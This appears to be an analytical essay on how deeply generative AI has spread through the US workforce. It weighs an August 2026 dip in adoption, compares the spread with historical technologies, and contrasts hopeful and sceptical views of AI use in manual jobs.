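The electricity figures can't go on the same chart as the survey figures because they measure different things. The figure of half of factory capacity is a share of horsepower. A mill with a single 300-horsepower electric motor turning its old shafts would count as fully electrified, even if no one in it worked any differently. A workshop where forty people used small electric drills alongside a 300-horsepower steam engine would count as almost entirely steam-powered. A survey asking workers whether they used electricity would give very different results, since anyone who worked under an electric lamp could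 say yes.

Horsepower is closer to a measure of depth, since it reflects how much of the work a technology does. The nearest equivalent for generative AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, which was 5.3% in August 2026. Electric motors provided a little under 5% of factory horsepower in 1899, so by this rough comparison generative AI is about where electricity was then. Comparing the share of workers who use AI, 40.5%, with the share of horsepower from electric motors would instead put AI at around 1915, making it look about fifteen years further along than it is.

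Depth of use can't be compared for computers, because in 1984 the government asked whether people used a computer at work but not for how long. A bank teller at a terminal all day and a shop manager who checked stock once a week each counted as one user. Hours per user might well have been higher for computers in 1984 than for chatbots today, because typists and data keyers spent most of the day at a screen.

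Cost also makes the comparison harder. Computers were expensive in 1984, so only 1.7% of households with incomes below $10,000 had one, compared with 22.9% of those with incomes of $50,000 or more. Outside work, 5% of adults used a computer, while 34% used generative AI in 2024. A firm that bought a computer for a clerk must have expected a substantial return, so the same adoption rate is weaker evidence of benefit for a free chatbot than for a computer.

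Steam-powered threshing is an extreme case of slow adoption despite a large benefit. American farmers began using steam engines to thresh grain in the 1860s. The machines raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, according to Deming and colleagues, yet they took about half a century to spread. Generative AI saves American workers about 2% of their hours and reached 40% of them in less than four years. A janitor can try a chatbot on a coffee break, without having to find the money for a machine or wait for someone to bring one, as farmers did.

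## Judging what follows for diffusion

Free chatbots helped generative AI spread quickly, but people can stop using them just as easily. The share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs rose every quarter from November 2024 to May 2026, then fell by nearly five points in August 2026.

### Has adoption stopped rising?

The table combines the quarterly series from Bick and colleagues with the August 2026 figure from Harvard University's tracker, which draws on the same survey.

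| Wave | Workers using generative AI for their job | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | −2.3 |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | +1.7 |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | +2.3 |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | +2.3 |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | +3.4 |
| February 2026 | 43.4% | +2.7 |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | +1.8 |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | −4.7 |

The other measures fell too. Generative AI assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2% in May, according to the tracker figures in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). In August, the figures were 5.3% and 2.1%. Results from the November 2026 wave do not seem to be out yet.

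Chance alone probably didn't cause the fall. Each wave includes about 3,500 workers, and if weighting doubles the variance, the standard error of a change between two waves is about 1.7 points. Chance would then produce a change of 4.7 points roughly once in 200 tries. Season is a weak explanation as well. Teachers on holiday might lower the August figure, but they were on holiday in August 2025 too, and adoption rose that summer. (One earlier summer is not much to go on.)

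That leaves a different mix of respondents or a real change, and there is evidence for each. If workers had given up on AI, most of those who quit would probably have been light users, so hours assisted should have fallen proportionally less than adoption. Instead, hours fell 16% and adoption fell 10%, which looks more like a survey wave with fewer AI enthusiasts. But such a wave should also have shown much less AI use outside work, and the share of adults using generative AI for any purpose fell only from 62% to 60.8%.

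A flat adoption rate of about 43% since February fits the last three waves much better than a continued rise of 2.4 points a quarter, which would have put August near 48%. So a pause seems more likely than either a collapse or continued growth.

A separate survey, reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), had already found a plateau. The survey covered about 25,000 American workers on a different online panel, with the same question, in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. Adoption rose sharply in early 2025, levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s, and dipped late in the year, when the Real-Time Population Survey recorded its fastest growth.

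Hartley and colleagues note that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" declined as well. That is weak evidence that adoption fell, since people with the app on their phones don't need to search for it. Their sample includes people over 65, which could explain a lower level of adoption but probably not a different trend. At least one of the two panels must have been wrong about late 2025, so it would be rash to treat one bad wave of either as a turning point.

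Other indicators mostly kept rising, though none measures quite the same thing:

- Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The figures come from Epoch AI's polling with Ipsos and include use outside work.
- Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, puts daily use at 30% of adults. The study comes from a technology industry lobby group. Its headline figure, that 75% have ever used generative AI, can't reveal a plateau, because people who quit still count.
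- According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card company, whose customers are probably keener on software than the average firm.
- In a summary of a Federal Reserve note, Gowder reports that over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. The Census Bureau's count for December to May was between 17% and 20%, so firms seem to have fallen a little short of their own plans.

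The growth in near-daily use is the hardest finding to reconcile with a real fall in work use. Both could be true if the growth came from people using AI at home, or if existing users used it more often while new people stopped taking it up.

### What extra adoption is worth

How much a pause matters depends on which jobs it affects. Bick and colleagues turn adoption into an economy-wide productivity gain by adding up the contribution of every task:

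aggregate gain = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

Here ωₜ is task *t*'s share of all work in the economy, and aₜ and gₜ are its adoption rate and gain, as before. An invented example with work split into two equal halves shows how these quantities combine.

| Half of all work | Gain for users | Adoption now | Contribution now | Adoption later | Contribution later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-exposure | 15% | 5% | 0.375% | 15% | 1.125% |
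| High-exposure | 25% | 35% | 4.375% | 55% | 6.875% |
| Total | | | 4.75% | | 8% |

Adoption triples in the low-exposure half and adds 0.75 points to productivity. In the high-exposure half, adoption rises by only slightly more than 50% but adds 2.5 points. A technology could therefore pass the low-exposure test easily even if most of its economic value came from office work.

Workers report saving only about 2% of their hours, so the totals are too high for today's economy. The formula counts someone who uses AI for one report in ten as using it for all report writing. If users applied AI to 44% of the work in each task they use it for, the starting total would fall from 4.75% to 2.1%, in line with the August figure.

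The formula also treats output from different tasks as interchangeable, which can exaggerate the benefit for manual jobs. Suppose a roofer works 40 hours a week, two of them on paperwork, and AI doubles the speed of the paperwork. The formula gives a gain of 5%, because it counts extra paperwork as if it were worth as much to customers as extra roofing. If the roofer spends the saved hour on roofs, roofing time goes from 38 hours to 39, a gain of 2.6%.

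All three quantities can change over time, and Bick and colleagues describe four ways the total could grow. Workers could learn to use AI for more tasks. Barriers around particular tasks could fall, for example if hospitals get chatbots that comply with medical privacy law. AI could improve. And the mix of work could shift as AI makes some tasks more valuable and takes over others, though their model isn't designed to predict which tasks will be affected in each way.

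### Does practice on one task spread to others?

The learning channel matters most for low-exposure jobs, because it could work without any new technology. In the model, part of the cost of using AI belongs to the worker, who has to find out what AI is good at and how to ask for it. Experience lowers this part:

worker's cost = starting cost − θ × experience

If θ is positive, someone who starts using a chatbot for directions may later try it on invoices. Bick and colleagues tested this in three ways.

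They first compared people who already used generative AI six months earlier with more recent users. Among 6,565 workers who used AI for at least one task, the experienced users used it for 0.43 more tasks, adjusting for age, sex, detailed occupation and the number of tasks they perform. The average worker performs 4.7 tasks.

Bick and colleagues then looked at whether AI use spreads between tasks. Suppose two workers both check orders, but one also prepares research reports, a task for which 61% of people use AI, while the other arranges deliveries, for which nobody in the sample does. If practice carries over, the first worker should be more likely to use AI on the orders as well. To exclude the effect of a worker's own enthusiasm, they scored each worker's other tasks by how often *other* people use AI for them, and used that score to isolate the part of the worker's AI use that comes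 from the job. A 10-point rise in use on the other tasks went with a rise of 5.4 to 7.0 points on the task in question.

The last test applied the same method to home use. Workers whose tasks led them to use AI at work were about 50 points more likely to use it outside work, with a standard error of 13 points.

These results fit the learning explanation, but they don't prove it. People who started early were probably keener on AI to begin with, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge, and keen people use AI for more things. The two later tests assume that, within a broad occupation group, the tasks a worker does are unrelated to how keen the worker is on AI. That is doubtful in a group that includes both building inspectors and labourers. Comparing people within the same detailed occupation would be fairer, but their tasks are too similar for the method to work well.

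Employers' purchases are another possible explanation for the spread between tasks. A firm that buys an AI subscription for report writing also makes it available for checking orders, whether or not anyone learned anything. The home-use result weakens this explanation, since a company subscription doesn't explain what people do in the evening. But that estimate, 50 points, is higher than the 37 points from a simple comparison, though removing the effect of enthusiasm should have lowered it. The difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

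Some learning effect seems likely, but the measured one is small. Adoption rose by about five percentage points in the six months to May 2026. If the five additional adopters in every 100 workers each add 0.43 tasks, that is about two more tasks out of the 470 that 100 workers perform, or less than half a percentage point. Learning would have to continue well beyond six months to make a big difference, and the survey question can't show whether it does.

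Average weekly hours among people who use AI for work have been flat since November 2024, which does not fit well with the learning explanation. Existing users may still have increased their hours while newcomers lowered the average. Suppose the average stayed at 5.5 hours while adoption rose from 31% to 45%, and the newcomers average 3.5 hours. The original users' average would then have risen from 5.5 hours to about 6.4. Following the same people over time would show whether this happened. A better test would be a trial that trained randomly chosen workers to use AI for one task, then measured their AI use on other tasks months later.

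Learning can make AI easier for janitors to use, but it can't make AI useful for tasks where it offers no gain. A janitor who masters chatbots will therefore use them at work only for the rota and messages to the manager. Janitors also have few work tasks to practise on. They may learn at home instead, but Bick and colleagues tested whether work use leads to home use, not the reverse.

### Two views of thin use

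On the hopeful view, the millions of people in low-exposure jobs who have already learned the basics should spend more hours using AI as they find more uses and the models improve. On the sceptical view, use will stay thin until firms reorganise work around AI, and in manual jobs until employers also buy robots or other equipment that can act on its output. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general version of the sceptical argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, which could take decades, as it did with electricity.

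The main question is whether individual habits or employers' decisions are limiting use. If habits are the limit, hours of use should rise as users gain experience, even in firms that do nothing. If employers' decisions are the limit, hours should rise mainly where firms invest.

Evidence from Denmark supports the sceptics on use. In their late 2024 survey of 11 exposed occupations, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 7% of workers used chatbots daily when their employers did nothing to encourage it. Where employers encouraged use and supplied tools and training, 28% did, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Employers who are keen on AI may also hire workers who are keen on it, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a fourfold difference.

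Using Danish administrative records, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out average effects above 2%. This held even in workplaces that supplied tools and training. A hopeful reader can reply that earnings are a poor measure of productivity. American users in 2024 reported saving 5.4% of their time, and if 30% of a gain that size went into pay, earnings would rise by 1.6%, too little to detect. A sceptic can reply that providing a subscription and a training course falls far short of reorganising a firm.

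How workers use the time they save suggests that little reorganisation has happened. In Denmark, 85% of users moved that time into other job tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users in the United States spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration. This is roughly what one would expect if each worker had a better personal tool but the firm worked as it did before.

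### Better and cheaper models

Continuing improvement, the second mark of a general-purpose technology, is the easiest to establish. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year. The halving every eight months that Baily and colleagues cited for the period to 2024 is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown.

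Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is much larger. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, faster than for any earlier transformative technology. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The two estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's covers anything that lowers the cost of an answer, presumably including cheaper chips and smaller models.

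Falling costs matter a great deal for agents that run for hours and for companies that want to build AI into their products, but much less for a housekeeper, who could already use a chatbot for free.

Better capabilities would help a roofer more than lower prices. In the adoption model, they raise both the share of workers who use AI and the gain to each user. Suppose adoption costs range evenly from 0 to 10 and AI offers a gain of 1.5 on some task, so 15% of workers use it. If a better AI model raises the gain to 3, adoption doubles to 30% and each user gains twice as much, which quadruples the total contribution. This is the best argument for the hopeful view of AI in manual work. An AI model that reliably diagnosed a leak from a video could increase both adoption and its value among roofers, and their employers would only have to allow phones on site.

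A better model brings no gain on manual tasks, such as nailing down shingles, until someone buys a machine to do them.

### The cost of reorganising

Manufacturing provides the best evidence of what happens when firms do invest. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to measure AI use in American factories in 2017 and 2021. They found that productivity fell at first. A factory that scored one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use was 1.33% less productive, even after they controlled for many other characteristics.

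McElheran and colleagues estimate a loss of about 44% for factories that were on the margin of adopting. They say the estimate doesn't apply to digitally advanced firms that were already prepared for AI. A loss that large is hard to believe as a typical result, but the direction of the effect is more credible.

The reasons for the losses help in judging generative AI. Factories that adopted AI built up more unfinished stock, bought more industrial robots and cut staff in the short term. Older factories did worst, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well. The factories that survived later grew. Among younger survivors, a one standard deviation increase in AI use went with about 2% faster growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. But the losses are better established than the recovery, because the growth figures leave out factories that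 closed.

All of this concerns industrial AI from before ChatGPT, such as systems that predict demand or check products for defects. A machinist who asks a chatbot about an error code does not cause that kind of disruption or get those gains. This fits well with the sceptical view that generative AI has spread among production workers without a dip because most firms have not yet rebuilt anything around it.

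Executives report little effect from AI so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. Over two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

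These answers are consistent with workers' reports of saving 2% of their hours. Sales per employee can change by more than that in a year because of prices or a lost customer, so an executive might not notice the effect. Workers may also not turn all of the saved time into output. But nine in ten executives would be unlikely to miss a technology that was already transforming most workplaces.

### How far apart the forecasts are

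The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expect 2.25%. These expectations fall between two forecasts that Humlum and Vestergaard contrast. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital), or less than 0.7% over ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

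The earliest version of Amodei's forecast has not come true. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, describe labour market effects as small and mixed. Acemoglu's forecast looks low compared with the time savings workers already report, though those savings may not all turn into output.

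Neither forecast is much help in predicting the result of the low-exposure test. Amodei's concerns office work, so it could come true without any janitor using a chatbot. Acemoglu's is compatible even with universal use among janitors, since the gains in those jobs might be tiny.

Carollo and colleagues say that AI appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology and will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity in time, although most firms use it lightly or not at all. They rely on Baily and colleagues for the three marks, so theirs is not a second, independent assessment.

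They also attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) gives more reason for hope about that sector, where productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But the sector includes software companies, whose work is very different from roofing, so its growth is encouraging about AI's value but almost irrelevant to how widely AI is useful.

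### What to watch

The table lists indicators that could show over the next year or so which of the two views is better supported. The thresholds are judgement calls, set far enough from the latest figures that ordinary noise is unlikely to cross them.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Result that favours deepening | Result that favours thin use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 40.5% | 45% or more in the next two waves | Below 43% in both |
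| Share of users' work hours assisted by AI | About 13% | 16% or more | 14% or less |
| Construction workers using it, four-wave average | 33.4% | 40% or more | Still about a third |
| Hours assisted in building and grounds cleaning | 0.8% | Above 2% in two successive waves | Below 1.5% |
| Tasks with adoption above 20% | 43% | More than half | Little change |
| Executives who see no productivity effect | 89% | Below 75% | Still near 90% |

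A single quarter should not count for much, because a change of less than about three percentage points in the national adoption rate is within sampling error, and the figures for occupation groups are far noisier. The share of cleaners' hours assisted by AI briefly hit 5.2% in February 2025, which is why the cleaning indicator needs two survey waves.

Hours per user is probably the most informative national figure. Adoption can rise because a few more people try a chatbot once, but deeper use takes more hours unless AI does the work unattended. Agents are making that exception important. A worker who leaves an agent running may report a few minutes of use for a task that once took an afternoon, so hours assisted would fall while AI did more. Time saved would then rise, which is why both figures are needed. In August, workers reported saving about 24 minutes for each hour spent with AI, up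 from 21 in May by the same rough calculation, a difference small enough to be noise.

A rise in these figures would show that use is deepening, but not whether habit or investment is the cause. To find out, researchers would need to compare workers in the same low-exposure job at firms that have bought new equipment or reorganised and at firms that haven't. If janitors' use of AI grew equally at both, the hopeful view that habit drives it would be right. If it grew only where the employer had put AI into the cleaning machines and the work schedule, the sceptics would be right, and the spread of generative AI in manual work would depend on how quickly employers replace their equipment.
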